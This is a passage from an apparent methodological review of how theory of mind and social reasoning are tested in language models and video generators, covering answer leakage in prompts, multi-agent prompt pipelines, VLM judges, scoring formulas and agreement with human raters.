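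GPT-5 did about as well as people in the inspection game and better than them in rock-paper-scissors. GPT-4.1 did much worse than people in the inspection game, with an average payoff of 18.5, but matched them at 27.8 when it had to predict the employer's choice before making its own. A higher payoff doesn't always come from predicting the opponent more accurately. Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved with this method, from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were less accurate than chance.

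Other researchers have moved to longer and richer stories. *MovieGraph-ToM*, by Wei, Ni and colleagues, has about 65,000 questions on thirty feature films. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 92.0% overall. It got 96.4% on single-choice questions but only 70.8% on multiple-choice ones, which Wei and colleagues attribute to well-made wrong options. If the multiple-choice questions can have several right answers, as the name suggests, part of the drop may be because there are more ways to get them wrong.

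The test is also less demanding than "feature films" implies, because for each question the model received only the relevant part of the script and at most five still images. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted the map of characters' beliefs on which the questions were based, which may have given it an advantage.

*MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a character should change her mind. For example, Noor thinks her cappuccino contains oat milk. If the foam tastes of almonds, she has good reason to change her mind, but if she only notices a carton of almond milk nearby, she doesn't. Over 2,415 items, the best models were right 86% of the time about whether the belief should change and 75% of the time about what the character would then believe. Three graduate students scored about 94% on both. Models often answered that the character should change her mind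 when the evidence was striking but inconclusive, such as the carton. The label on Sam's bag may have misled the earlier models in a similar way.

Newer models don't always score higher. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 11,117 questions from nine text benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Luna averaged 70.9%, slightly below the 71.6% averaged by a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. On *SimpleToM*, which includes questions about what a character knows and how the character will behave, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 49.7%, no better than guessing between two options. The models had to answer with only an option's label, which may lower the score of a model that does better when it can reason in writing first.

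Capable models now pass ordinary false-belief stories, and GPT-4 passed most of the controls that its predecessor failed. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), a review, one team found that GPT-4 did better than people on beliefs nested six deep. Models still struggle to keep track of what every character knows, and to judge whether evidence should change somebody's mind. It is unclear whether they would still fail the transparent-bag story, because none of these 2026 studies repeated Ullman's stories. The studies also mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models at the end of 2026 may do better.

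### Lessons for later tests

Newly written stories prevent a model from relying on memorised wording, but it can still rely on memorised plots. Kosinski's forty stories were new, yet davinci-003 could pass most of them by following a familiar pattern. New stories also stop being new to models once developers train on them. Ullman warned that this could happen to any published set of alterations, and acknowledged in a footnote that he had probably contributed to the problem. Familiarity is also a problem when testing video generators, because a scene that nobody has filmed may still resemble thousands of existing ones.

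Matched controls solve the problem of a familiar plot if each story and its controls are scored as a set. Had Kosinski averaged over all the sentences, a model that always trusted the label would have earned many points from the stories in which trusting it gives the right answer. Scoring the clothespin scene as a set would mean giving a video generator credit only if it gets both the dropped and the thrown versions right. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, ask for controls that go further than Kosinski's by also ruling out learned associations, as researchers who study animals try to do.

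The closer a control is to the original, the fewer explanations are left when a model answers the two differently. Pi and colleagues could identify the inference GPT-4 was missing because two of their sentences differed by only a word or two. An experimenter can make equally small changes to the prompt for an image-to-video generator.

People can easily overlook small changes, however, as Strachan's study of 757 participants showed. Researchers therefore need to test each altered scene on people before using it to evaluate a model. If half the viewers don't notice that the bag is transparent, a video in which Sam expects chocolate is weak evidence about the generator's social reasoning.

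## Turning an experiment into a video prompt without giving away the answer

A story about Sam and the popcorn can end by asking what she thinks is in the bag, but a video prompt has no closing question. It describes the start of a scene and must stop before the behaviour being tested. If the prompt includes "the woman comforts the girl", the generator only has to depict what is described. Wording that states or strongly suggests the tested behaviour is called answer leakage.

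### Three agents

To keep the prompts in SVBench from giving away the answer, Peng and colleagues split the writing among three agents. Each agent is an AI model that follows instructions for one job and needs no extra training.

| Agent | Receives | Produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment Understanding | A description of a psychology experiment | A fuller description, the key concepts, the test point and the expected behaviour |
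| Prompt Synthesis | That analysis | Several concrete scenes with different characters, objects and places |
| Critic | Each scene, together with the test point | Approval, or a note that names the fault and suggests edits; also easy, medium and hard versions |

The test point is the ability the experiment is meant to reveal. For Warneken and Tomasello's dropped marker, it might be whether a bystander understands that the man wants the marker and can't get it, and the expected behaviour would be that the bystander fetches it. Without this step, an AI model could easily write a scene that includes the marker and the toddler but no longer tests that ability, for example by leaving the marker where the man can simply pick it up.

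The second agent follows four rules. It describes only what a camera could record, leaving out thoughts and outcomes. It limits the action to what fits in five to ten seconds. It uses specific characters, such as a toddler or a dog, instead of "an agent". It keeps the expected behaviour separate from the description, so that the judge can receive it without the video generator receiving it too.

The critic then looks for words that describe or interpret mental states, such as "realizes" or "feels sad". It also compares the scene with the test point and flags any text that says the bystander helps, somebody picks the right tool, or somebody finds the hidden object. A faulty scene goes back to the second agent with the critic's note, and the two repeat this until the critic finds no more faults.

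### The book on the high shelf

Peng and colleagues illustrate the critic's work with a scene about helping. The first draft reads, "The woman realizes the man cannot reach the book and decides to help." In the corrected version, the man stretches for a book on a high shelf but can't reach it. Then "the woman notices this and walks toward the shelf."

The first half of the correction is an improvement. The draft stated the man's problem by saying that the woman realizes it, whereas the new version shows him stretching, so the generator has to infer why.

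The second half of the correction is worse than what it replaces. "Notices" is a mental-state word, like "realizes". The draft also said that the woman would help but not how, while the correction gives her first action. A generator that merely animates the words will show a man failing to reach a book and a woman then walking up to the shelf, and most viewers will think she is coming to help. The generator only has to add her taking the book down and giving it to him.

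A version of the prompt that followed the rules would end sooner, with the man's fingers stopping short of the book and a woman standing a few steps away, facing him. It would leave her next action to the generator.

The critic went wrong here because removing mental-state words and preventing leaks are different jobs. Four ways of describing the woman in the ice cream scene show how they come apart:

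| | Her response is left open | Her response is given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mental-state words | She sits at the other end of the bench | She kneels and opens her arms |
| Mental-state words | She sees that the girl is upset | She decides to help and goes over |

A ban on mental-state words removes both descriptions in the bottom row, but the descriptions that give away the answer are in the right-hand column. The ban therefore allows the description of the kneeling woman, which gives away the answer, and removes the one of the woman who sees that the girl is upset, even though the generator would still have to work out what she does. *MindWorldBench* relies on prompts of this last kind, called zero-action prompts, which state what a character believes, wants or perceives but name no action.

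### Setting the difficulty

The critic makes a scene easier or harder by adding or removing cues. A cue may be psychological (a glance or a facial expression), motor (reaching or pointing) or contextual (where an object lies). Easy prompts have more cues than a viewer needs, medium prompts have just enough, and hard prompts leave out or obscure the main ones. The supplement to SVBench gives prompts at all three levels for two of the tasks.

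| Task | Level | Scene in the prompt | Expected behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze following | Easy | A woman looks at a red toy on the floor and points to it for a moment, while the boy next to her watches her | The boy looks at the toy |
| Gaze following | Medium | She looks at the toy without pointing, and the boy "seems to notice her shift in attention" | The boy looks at the toy |
| Gaze following | Hard | She looks at the toy without pointing, while the boy watches her | The boy looks at the toy |
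| Empathic concern | Easy | A girl cries over ice cream she has dropped, and a woman kneels in front of her with open arms | The woman hugs the girl or comforts her with words |
| Empathic concern | Medium | The girl cries beside the ice cream, and a woman nearby turns to look straight at her | The woman goes over and comforts her |
| Empathic concern | Hard | The girl cries on a park bench, with the cone on the ground and a woman at the other end of the bench | The woman notices the girl and offers comfort |

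In gaze following, the boy is the character under test. The easy prompt adds a sign from the *woman*, whose pointing makes it more obvious what she is interested in. Whether he turns his head is still up to the generator, so this is a proper cue. (It does let a generator pass by having the boy follow her finger and ignore her eyes, and SVBench has a separate task for pointing.)

The medium prompt is less sound. The woman does exactly what she does in the hard prompt, and the only addition is that the boy seems to notice. The critic should have deleted that phrase, which also describes the start of the response the generator is supposed to produce.

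The empathic concern prompts test how the woman responds to the girl's crying and the dropped ice cream. These cues are much the same at all three levels, but the levels differ in how much the woman has already done about them. By the end of the easy prompt, she has noticed the girl, come over, got down to her height and opened her arms. Peng and colleagues call the kneeling a comforting cue, but it is already most of the comforting. A generator that didn't connect the tears to the ice cream could still complete the hug, because a hug usually follows when an adult kneels in front of a child with open arms.

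The hard prompt also requires more animation. The woman has to notice the girl, move along the bench and comfort her within eight seconds for the commercial generators, or five for the open-source ones. In the easy version she only has to close her arms. A generator might fail the hard version because it ran out of time. Gaze following doesn't have this problem, since the boy's part is the same at every level and there is less to draw in the hard prompt than in the easy one. So "hard" means something different in each task, which may help explain why two of the four commercial generators scored better on hard prompts than on easy ones.

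The ice cream scene could be made easier or harder by changing only what the girl does. In an easy version, she could look up at the woman and hold out the empty cone. In a hard version, she could have her back turned, so that only her shaking shoulders show that she is crying. In both, the woman would start with her hands in her lap.

### What human raters thought of the prompts

Peng and colleagues asked people to judge prompts from three versions of the pipeline. The raters gave each prompt a single verdict on whether it correctly expressed the intended kind of reasoning while staying neutral and not leaking the answer.

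| Version of the pipeline | Prompts that passed |
| --- | --- |
| No understanding step | 66.8% |
| Understanding and synthesis | 75.9% |
| Understanding, synthesis and critic | 86.9% |

These are averages over the seven dimensions of social reasoning. The pass rate rose at both steps in every dimension, so the improvement is probably real, although Peng and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how many prompts they judged. Adding the critic nearly halved the share of rejected prompts, from 24.1% to 13.1%. Peng and colleagues didn't test a critic without the understanding step, so it isn't clear how much that step adds when a critic can catch mistakes.

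The critic had approved every prompt in the last row, because the pipeline releases only approved prompts, so roughly one approved prompt in eight had a fault that a person could see. The verdicts don't show which fault it was, which matters because the faults distort a generator's score in opposite directions. A leaked answer makes the generator look better at social reasoning than it is, while a scene that misses the point of the experiment can make it look worse, because there may be no good way to continue it.

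The raters may also have been lenient about leaks. Of the seven dimensions, emotion and prosocial behaviour, which includes the kneeling woman, had the highest pass rate, at 88.2%. Her prompt could be among the 11.8% they rejected. But if other easy prompts in that dimension were written in the same way, strict raters would have rejected more of them.

A more direct test for leaks would be to show people only the part of the prompt that describes the character under test. Many people who read only "a woman kneels down and opens her arms" would predict a hug, even without knowing about the girl or the ice cream. If the description were instead "a woman sits at one end of a bench", hardly anyone would predict that she is about to comfort someone. If people can guess the expected behaviour without the evidence that is supposed to prompt it, a video generator can also produce it without using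 that evidence.

### "Intending to retrieve" the toy

The supplement also includes a Sally-Anne prompt, in which a woman puts a toy mouse in a blue shoe box and leaves the room. A girl moves the mouse to a red bag, and the woman comes back "intending to retrieve" it.

This breaks the rule against mental states as plainly as "decides to help" did, but it does much less harm because it doesn't reveal where the woman will look, which is what the prompt is meant to test. She intends to get the mouse back, and she could go to either the box or the bag to do that. The box is the right answer only because of her false belief.

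The phrase is even useful because, as Bennett argued, an action is evidence of what someone believes only if we know what they want. If the prompt just said that the woman comes back, she might sit down and read a newspaper, and we would learn nothing about where she thinks the mouse is. The original experimenters supplied the same information when they asked children where Sally would look *for her marble*. The critic would do better to allow mental states that the experiment takes as given and remove only those that the generator is supposed to infer.

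The example also shows why the first agent has to get the expected behaviour exactly right. Peng and colleagues say that the woman in a clip that failed this test doesn't search in line with her belief, and they cite the fact that she never checks the red bag. But she has no reason to look in the bag, at least until she has found the box empty. A judge working from that description could reward the mistake that the Sally-Anne test is designed to detect.

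### How much to leave open

The hard version of the ice cream scene gives no hint of the woman's response, but it allows several sensible ones. She might comfort the girl, look around for the girl's parents, or wait a little to see whether somebody comes. A clip of her waiting could be marked wrong because it shows a woman sitting still.

Real adults don't always help either, so a generator that reproduced their behaviour faithfully would lose marks for it. Verdi (2009), in *Would New Yorkers help a lost child?*, repeated a 1977 experiment in which a child asked strangers in New York for help. This time the child was nine or ten and approached 146 people, of whom 61.6% helped, up from 46% in the original. Unlike that child, the girl on the bench doesn't ask anyone for help. New Yorkers' responses to a lost child are only a rough guide to how a woman would respond to a crying child on the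 same bench, and people may expect more kindness from a character in a short scene than from a passer-by.

Normal behavior also depends on details that the prompt leaves out. In *Young Children Show the Bystander Effect in Helping Situations*, five-year-olds nearly always helped an experimenter when they were alone with her, but helped significantly less often when other people who could have helped were present. When a barrier kept the others from helping, the children helped as often as they did alone. The hard prompt doesn't specify whether the park is empty, so a text-to-video generator may add people in the background. If it does, the woman has more reason to leave the girl to somebody else.

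The prompt could settle this without giving away the answer by saying that the girl is about four and is looking at the woman, and that nobody else is in sight. These details narrow down what a reasonable person would do, but they don't describe the woman doing it. Adding detail to the circumstances and not to the response therefore reduces the conflict between saying too much and saying too little. Some conflict remains, because a woman alone with a lost-looking four-year-old might still reasonably call for the parents before offering any comfort.

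Designers of physics tests face a similar choice, and some state the outcome in the prompt. Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *PhyGround*, point out that a prompt about a ball rolling across a table allows several endings, which makes scores hard to reproduce. They therefore add that the ball reaches the edge and falls off. Of the seven physics benchmarks they compare, including their own, two state the expected outcome. This works for physics because the generator still has to make the ball fall convincingly. In a social test, the task is to work out that the woman would comfort the girl, so a prompt that mentions this would test only whether the model can depict it.

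Research on non-social tasks suggests that telling a generator the answer often helps less than one might think. *MME-CoF-Pro* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven generators on 303 tasks, such as tracing a path through a maze, with and without a text hint describing the key steps. The hints raised the average share of steps completed from 55.9% to 60.1% for Veo 3.1 and from 49.9% to 57.3% for Sora 2, but lowered it slightly for Kling 2.1. One generator, given a hint about how an elf should move, added a second elf that moved instead. Adding more cues to a prompt didn't reliably make the task easier either. When Sora 2 received increasingly detailed hints for a puzzle about crossing a frozen lake, its score went up and down with no clear trend.

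*VGI-Bench* (2026) went further and spelled out the whole solution to tasks such as mazes and the Tower of Hanoi. Some generators made limited gains but often still failed to draw the full solution.

Giving away the answer may help a generator more in a social scene than in a maze, because a hug is probably easier to draw than a route. But even a complete answer doesn't guarantee a pass, so the prompt with the kneeling woman could serve as a control. If a generator can't complete the hug when the woman is already in front of the girl, holding her arms open, then its failure on the harder version, with the woman on the bench, is no evidence about whether it can infer that the girl needs comfort. If it completes the hug but leaves the woman on the bench idle, it becomes more likely that it failed to make that inference, though the longer sequence of movements could still be the problem.

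Another solution is to accept that a scene can continue in several ways and generate it many times. Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *PAWBench*, did this for physical events, making fifty clips from the same picture and prompt. For events with known odds, such as a coin toss, they compared how often each outcome appeared with how often it should. Their measure is the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|,

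where p(y) is the share of clips that end in outcome y, and q(y) is the correct share. If a generator's coin lands heads in 70% of clips, the distance is ½ (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. For events whose odds nobody can work out, such as the result of rolling a bowling ball, they listed the possible outcomes and counted how many of them appeared at least once.

Suppose a panel of people read the hard version of the ice cream prompt, and 80% expect the woman to comfort the girl, 15% expect her to look for the parents and 5% expect her to do nothing. If these outcomes appear in 30%, 10% and 60% of a generator's fifty clips, the distance is ½ (0.5 + 0.05 + 0.55) = 0.55. A generator that left the woman idle in most of its clips would do badly, even though no single one of those clips would count as a mistake.

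The method doesn't transfer perfectly. Pu and colleagues only used scenes in which the uncertainty comes from the physical process, whereas much of the uncertainty in the park bench scene comes from what the prompt leaves out. The right proportions are also harder to establish than the odds of a fair coin, because a panel in another country might expect something different of the woman, and Verdi's figures suggest that what people actually do can change within a generation. Generating fifty clips for every prompt would be expensive too.

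## How a vision-language model scores a generated video

The simplest way to score a generated video, such as the park bench clip, is to compare it with a correct one. *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), a benchmark of general video quality, describes two traditional metrics that do this pixel by pixel. A blurry copy can score well on them, and neither measures whether the events make sense.

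This doesn't work for the park bench scene, because the woman could comfort the girl in many ways. If researchers filmed a hug and used it as the reference, a clip in which she hands the girl a tissue would lose marks for being different. A clip in which the woman never moves might even score higher, because more of its pixels could match the reference.

Peng and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, to judge whether the clip follows the social logic of the experiment. The model receives the clip and what they call "minimal experimental metadata". Each prompt in SVBench comes with an expected behaviour and a question. For gaze following, the question is whether the boy looks at the red toy.

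The questions for the ice cream scene are less suitable. In the supplement, Peng and colleagues pair the easy prompt with "What will the woman do next?" and the medium one with "What is the woman likely to do?" Both call for a prediction, so a judge could answer "comfort the girl" after watching a clip in which the woman ignores her. "Does the woman comfort the girl?" would be safer, because the answer depends on what the clip shows.

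A judge model that is given the expected behaviour may also report it when the clip doesn't show it. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by scoring the clip in two steps. A vision-language model first answers questions about the clip from what is visible, and a language model then compares those answers with the correct ones.

### Five yes-or-no questions

SVBench's judge answers five questions about each clip, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Peng and colleagues give two worked examples, one about gaze following and one about helping someone reach a pen.

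| Dimension | What the judge checks | Gaze clip | Pen clip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D1: Core paradigm | Does the clip show the behaviour the experiment is about? | 0 | 1 |
| D2: Faithfulness to the prompt | Does it show the people, objects and place in the prompt? | 0 | 1 |
| D3: Social coherence | Do the characters' actions make causal and social sense? | 0 | 1 |
| D4: Effective cues | Does it clearly show the important cues, such as glances and gestures? | 0 | 1 |
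| D5: Video plausibility | Is the picture stable? | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 1 of 5 (20%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

The overall score is the mean of the five answers:

S = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + D5) / 5.

The second question prevents a generator from passing if it shows an easier scene than the one in the prompt. The fifth helps distinguish clips that fail because the picture becomes incoherent from those that fail because the characters do the wrong thing.

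In the gaze example, a woman's gaze should lead a man to look at a drawer. The generated video instead showed them talking and looking at each other. It got a point for plausibility because the picture was fine. It got no point for the core paradigm, because the man didn't follow her gaze to the drawer, and none for faithfulness, because the prompt hadn't asked for a conversation. It also got no point for cues, because the ones needed for gaze following were missing.

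The zero for social coherence is harder to justify. People normally look at each other while they talk, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a clip like this can appear "socially coherent on the surface". The judge seems to have scored whether the behaviour fit the experiment, which nearly repeats the first question and would mean that the generator lost two points for one mistake.

The low score is also weak evidence of whether the generator can predict what the man would do, because the clip contains no gaze for him to follow. The generator failed to set up the test, much as it would if the man in the helping experiment could reach his own marker.

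In the simpler pen example, a woman tries several times to reach a pen and fails, and a boy notices and helps her. The clip matches the prompt, the failed attempts make her goal clear, the boy's response makes sense, and the video is visually coherent. The judge answered yes to all five questions.

Peng and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions because they think vision-language models can't apply a fine numerical scale consistently. A score of seven for a clip of a queue may not mean the same as a seven for a clip of a hug. A factual question, such as whether a character reacted to what they could see, should get more consistent answers. This is plausible, but they don't test it by comparing the two formats directly.

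### What the average hides

The five answers count equally, although only the first and third are about social reasoning. Suppose a clip shows the bench, the cone and the sobbing girl as the prompt describes, but the woman glances at the girl and then goes back to gazing across the park. The judge would probably answer yes on faithfulness, cues and plausibility, and no on the core paradigm and social coherence, so the clip would score 60%.

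A generator that made only clips like this would also score 60% overall. That is higher than two commercial generators in SVBench, Hailuo 02 (56.4%) and Kling 2.5 Turbo (52.2%), even though its characters would never do what the experiment was testing.

A generator could score up to 80% without ever passing the core question. The highest overall score in SVBench is 79.6%, for OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro. Sora must have passed the core question on some clips, because it scored 100% on empathic concern, but readers couldn't tell that from its overall score.

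Averages are even harder to interpret when there are few clips. For the long tasks, Peng and colleagues used one scene per experiment at three levels of difficulty. Every task score is a multiple of one fifteenth, which fits one clip per level and five answers per clip. A generator called Self-Forcing scored 40% on the Sally-Anne test, or six yeses out of fifteen. All three clips could have been stable and followed the prompt without showing the woman search where she believes the toy is. The same score could also have come from one perfect clip, one that was only stable and one that failed every question.

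*WorldReasonBench* provides evidence that visual appeal can change how generators rank. Wu and colleagues gave eleven generators two scores. One is a weighted average of ratings, with 40% for reasoning, 30% for consistency over time and 30% for visual appeal. The other is based on detailed questions about what happens in the clip. Some of their scenes about people are similar to SVBench's, such as one in which a man notices that a woman has dropped her wallet. On the scenes about people, Kling ranked first on the weighted average, with 87.2 out of 100, but fifth on the questions, with 32.5. Sora 2 ranked first on the questions, with 44.7. The two scores use different scales, so Kling's numbers can't be compared directly, but its lower rank on the questions suggests that the ratings rewarded something other than showing the correct events.

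A simple remedy is to count a clip only if it passes the core question. Researchers could then ignore the other four answers or use them to grade the clips that pass.

| Clip | D1 to D5 | Mean of five | Core question only | Mean, but zero if D1 is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The man and woman talk and ignore the drawer | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| The woman glances at the girl and stays put | 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
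| The woman comforts the girl, but her hand melts into the girl's coat | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| The boy helps with the pen | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The core question alone gives the clearest result, the share of clips in which the expected behaviour appears. But the judge's mistakes affect both alternatives to the mean more than they affect the mean itself. If the judge wrongly answers no to the core question about the pen clip, the mean falls from 100% to 80%, while the other two scores fall to zero.

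Both also give zero to the first two clips, but the first never sets up the experiment, while the second sets it up correctly and shows the woman failing to respond. Only the second is much evidence about social reasoning. Researchers could separate these failures by reporting what share of the faithful and plausible clips pass the core question. If 30 of 50 clips set up the park bench scene properly and the woman comforts the girl in 12 of those 30, the result is 40%. The other 20 clips would be reported separately. *MindWorldBench* also measures visual quality separately from whether characters act on their intentions, so good visuals can't make up for the wrong action.

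Wu and colleagues take a middle course in their question-based score, which multiplies two numbers instead of adding them:

Score = A^0.8 × d^0.2.

A is the accuracy on all questions, and d is the average accuracy on two kinds of question, about the order of events and about their causes. If both A and d are 60%, the score is 60%. If A is 60% but d is 30%, the score falls to about 52%. The penalty is mild, but a generator with 0% accuracy on both order and causes would score zero, however well it drew the objects.

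### Ratings from one to ten

Yes-or-no answers also lose information about degree. A woman who pats the girl once on the shoulder and a woman who sits with her until she stops crying may both get full marks. *OmniHuman* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead has Gemini 3 Pro rate clips of two people from 1 to 10 on three qualities. Interaction naturalness covers eye contact, gestures and responses such as nodding. Listener realism covers whether the right person speaks while the other listens naturally. Emotion similarity covers whether the two people's feelings fit each other and the situation.

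Such ratings can separate a stiff hug from a warm one, but they measure how natural an interaction looks, not whether it is the right one for the situation. The conversation clip, which got one point out of five in SVBench, might score well on naturalness because the two people keep eye contact.

Small differences in score are also hard to interpret. The eight generators averaged between 5.50 and 7.00 on naturalness. When Zhu and colleagues gave one of them, LTX-2, extra training on footage of people, its average rose from 6.47 to 6.53. A viewer might not notice any difference, and readers can't tell from the average what improved.

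Reporting the three ratings separately helps because a single average would have hidden that one generator, Ovi, scored highest for emotion similarity and lowest for listener realism.

### Lists of questions with marking guides

Inbasekar and colleagues reject yes-or-no questions for nearly the opposite reason to Peng's team. They argue that vision-language models tend to answer yes unless a failure is obvious, so most generators get similarly high scores.

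A judge's tendency to answer yes is a real concern for SVBench, where a yes always earns a point, because it would make every generator look better than it is. Similarly, LLaMA2-70B's tendency to answer that characters don't know things helped it on the faux pas stories. There is less sign that scores cluster together, since SVBench's overall scores range from 27.6% to 79.6%.

In *WORLDJEN*, an AI model takes each prompt and writes ten questions on each of up to sixteen aspects of quality. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, answers each question from 1 (a major failure) to 5 (flawless), following a written guide. It sees the questions and frames from the clip but not the prompt, so anybody can inspect the criteria it used. Social reasoning isn't one of the sixteen aspects, but the format would suit it. For example, the judge could rate how the woman responds to the girl, giving 1 for no reaction,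 3 for a concerned look and 5 for going over to comfort her.

Even with a marking guide, scores depend on which model is the judge. When Inbasekar and colleagues gave the same clips and questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, its scores averaged about one point lower than Gemini's. The generator Veo 3.1, for example, got 4.28 from Gemini and 3.25 from Claude. That supports Peng's worry about numerical scales. But both judges ranked the six generators in the same order, so a scale can still be good enough for ranking when one judge marks every clip.

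Long lists of questions don't solve the problem of averaging either. If nine of ten questions were about the bench, the cone and the tears, a clip in which the woman does nothing could score (9 × 5 + 1) / 10 = 4.6 out of 5. The lists also take more computation. The judge gave 47,160 answers for 300 clips, or about 157 per clip, compared with five in SVBench.

### Choosing between two clips

The judge can watch two clips and pick the better one, without using a numerical scale. Wu and colleagues found that judges matched people's preferences more often this way than when they scored each clip alone.

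Researchers can turn the choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each generator a strength p and assumes that

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

A generator with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. The model finds the strengths that best fit all the choices. But the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of generators, from 15 pairs per prompt for six generators to 55 for eleven.

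More seriously, the result is only relative. If the woman ignores the girl in both clips, one clip still wins, perhaps because its lighting is better. A generator could therefore rank first without ever showing the woman offer the girl comfort.

The comparison can also favour one clip for reasons unrelated to its content. The judge in *WorldReasonBench* was given eight frames from each clip, whatever its length. It ranked two versions of Sora 2 first and second, while people ranked them fifth and sixth. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to Sora's longer clips, because eight frames spread over more time show more events. Using so few frames is a particular problem for social scenes, because a character's quick glance could fall between frames that, in an eight-second clip, would be about a second apart.

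The word "better" is also vague. Inbasekar and colleagues found that two human raters picked the same clip only 66.9% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. One rater went through all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time, so much of the disagreement probably came from different tastes rather than carelessness. A narrower question, such as which woman responds better to the girl's distress, would leave less room for taste. The judge would first need to check that each woman responds at all, using a yes-or-no question like SVBench's.

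## How far the automatic judge can be trusted

If Gemini reports that the woman comforted the girl when the woman only sat down nearby, the generator gets credit for behaviour it never showed. Researchers check how often a judge makes such mistakes by asking people to score some of the same clips.

### SVBench's 160 clips

Peng and colleagues picked 20 clips at random from each of their eight generators, and people scored them on the same five yes-or-no questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered. The human and Gemini pass rates had similar profiles, which Peng and colleagues describe as a high degree of alignment.

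Similar pass rates don't show that Gemini and the people passed the same clips. If Gemini passed the first ten of a generator's twenty clips and people passed the last ten, both pass rates would be 50%, even though Gemini and the people disagreed about every clip. The real disagreement is surely much smaller, but pass rates alone can't show how large it is. The sample of twenty clips per generator is also small, so a 50% pass rate on a question has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points in either direction.

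People were consistently stricter than Gemini on the two questions about social reasoning, core paradigm and social coherence. They were consistently more lenient on faithfulness to the prompt, cues and picture stability, and passed nearly every clip on those. So Gemini doesn't have the general tendency to answer yes that worried Inbasekar's team.

Since the overall score is the mean of all five answers, these differences can cancel out. The figures below are invented to show how.

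| Question | Gemini's pass rate | People's pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core paradigm | 60% | 40% |
| Faithfulness to the prompt | 80% | 95% |
| Social coherence | 60% | 40% |
| Effective cues | 80% | 95% |
| Video plausibility | 80% | 95% |
| Mean | 72% | 73% |

The means are almost the same, but people saw the expected behaviour in a third fewer clips than Gemini did. If the real differences are similar, SVBench's overall scores could be close to those people would give and still overstate how often the characters behave as expected.

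Peng and colleagues think people are stricter than Gemini because they want every step in the chain of causes to be right. For example, Gemini might accept a scene that a human viewer would reject because a woman sits down beside the girl but never looks at her. Human judgment is the better standard here because the test is whether a scene makes social sense to people.

### Agreement beyond chance

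In *MindWorldBench*, ten experts scored 100 generated videos using the same criteria as the automatic judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's verdict matched the experts' majority verdict on 92% of clips for whether the character acted on the mental state in the prompt, and on 89% for whether the scene afterwards stayed consistent with the facts.

Agreement rates can be high even if the judge is useless. The benchmark's eleven generators averaged about 29% for acting on the mental state. If people passed 29 of the 100 clips, a judge that failed every clip without watching would agree with them 71% of the time.

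Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of clips on which the two sides agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them passes a clip. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

*MindWorldBench* does not report kappa or how many of the 100 clips passed. If we assume that Gemini and the experts each passed 29 clips, based on the 29% average, then 92% agreement would give the following verdicts.

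| | People pass | People fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini passes | 25 | 4 | 29 |
| Gemini fails | 4 | 67 | 71 |
| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

By chance, both would pass a clip 8.4% of the time (0.29 × 0.29) and both would fail it 50.4% of the time (0.71 × 0.71), so chance agreement, p_e, is about 0.588. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588), or about 0.81, compared with 0 for the judge that fails everything. Researchers usually regard a kappa of 0.81 as strong agreement.

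Kappa depends on the assumed pass rate. It would be 0.84 if each side had passed half the clips, but 0.56 if each had passed only a tenth. The same calculation for scene consistency, using the generators' average pass rate of about 57%, gives 0.78.

Even with a kappa of 0.81, people would reject four of the 29 clips that Gemini passes, or about one in seven. Mistakes are more likely when a result depends on more than one clip. *MindWorldBench* uses counterfactual pairs, which are prompts for the same picture that differ only in the character's mental state. If Gemini is right about 92% of single clips and its mistakes are independent, it will be right about both clips in a pair only 85% of the time. An 8% error rate can't explain the gap of nearly 48 points between the best and worst generators, but it could easily explain a gap of one or two points.

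The experts and Gemini followed the same instructions, so their agreement shows that Gemini applies the criteria much as people do, but it doesn't show that the criteria are right. For example, Peng and colleagues fault the woman in the failed Sally-Anne clip for never checking the red bag. A judge and ten experts who followed that description could all agree and still be mistaken. Taking the majority view also hides how divided the experts were, because a vote of six to four counts the same as a unanimous one.

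The judge in *MindWorldBench* also has an easier task than the one in SVBench. Before scoring, it identifies the facts of the scene, the character's mental state and two candidate actions, then decides which of the two actions the clip shows, if either. Whether a man opens the left box or the right one is a simpler question than whether people's behaviour makes social sense. Gemini's ratings on a scale of one to five, which leaves more room for opinion, correlated with the experts' at 0.78 for visual quality and 0.81 for commonsense plausibility.

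### Heads and eyes

Several of SVBench's tasks depend on where somebody is looking, and there is good evidence that vision-language models are bad at detecting this. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) took 1,360 photographs of a man at a table, looking at one of the two to four objects on it. The model had to pick that object from a list.

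A preliminary test used 900 other photographs, which showed two women. The 59 human participants were right 89% of the time, but 94 of the 111 vision-language models did not do significantly better than chance. The main study tested a handful of models in more depth, showing each one every photograph 16 times with differently worded prompts.

| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
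| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
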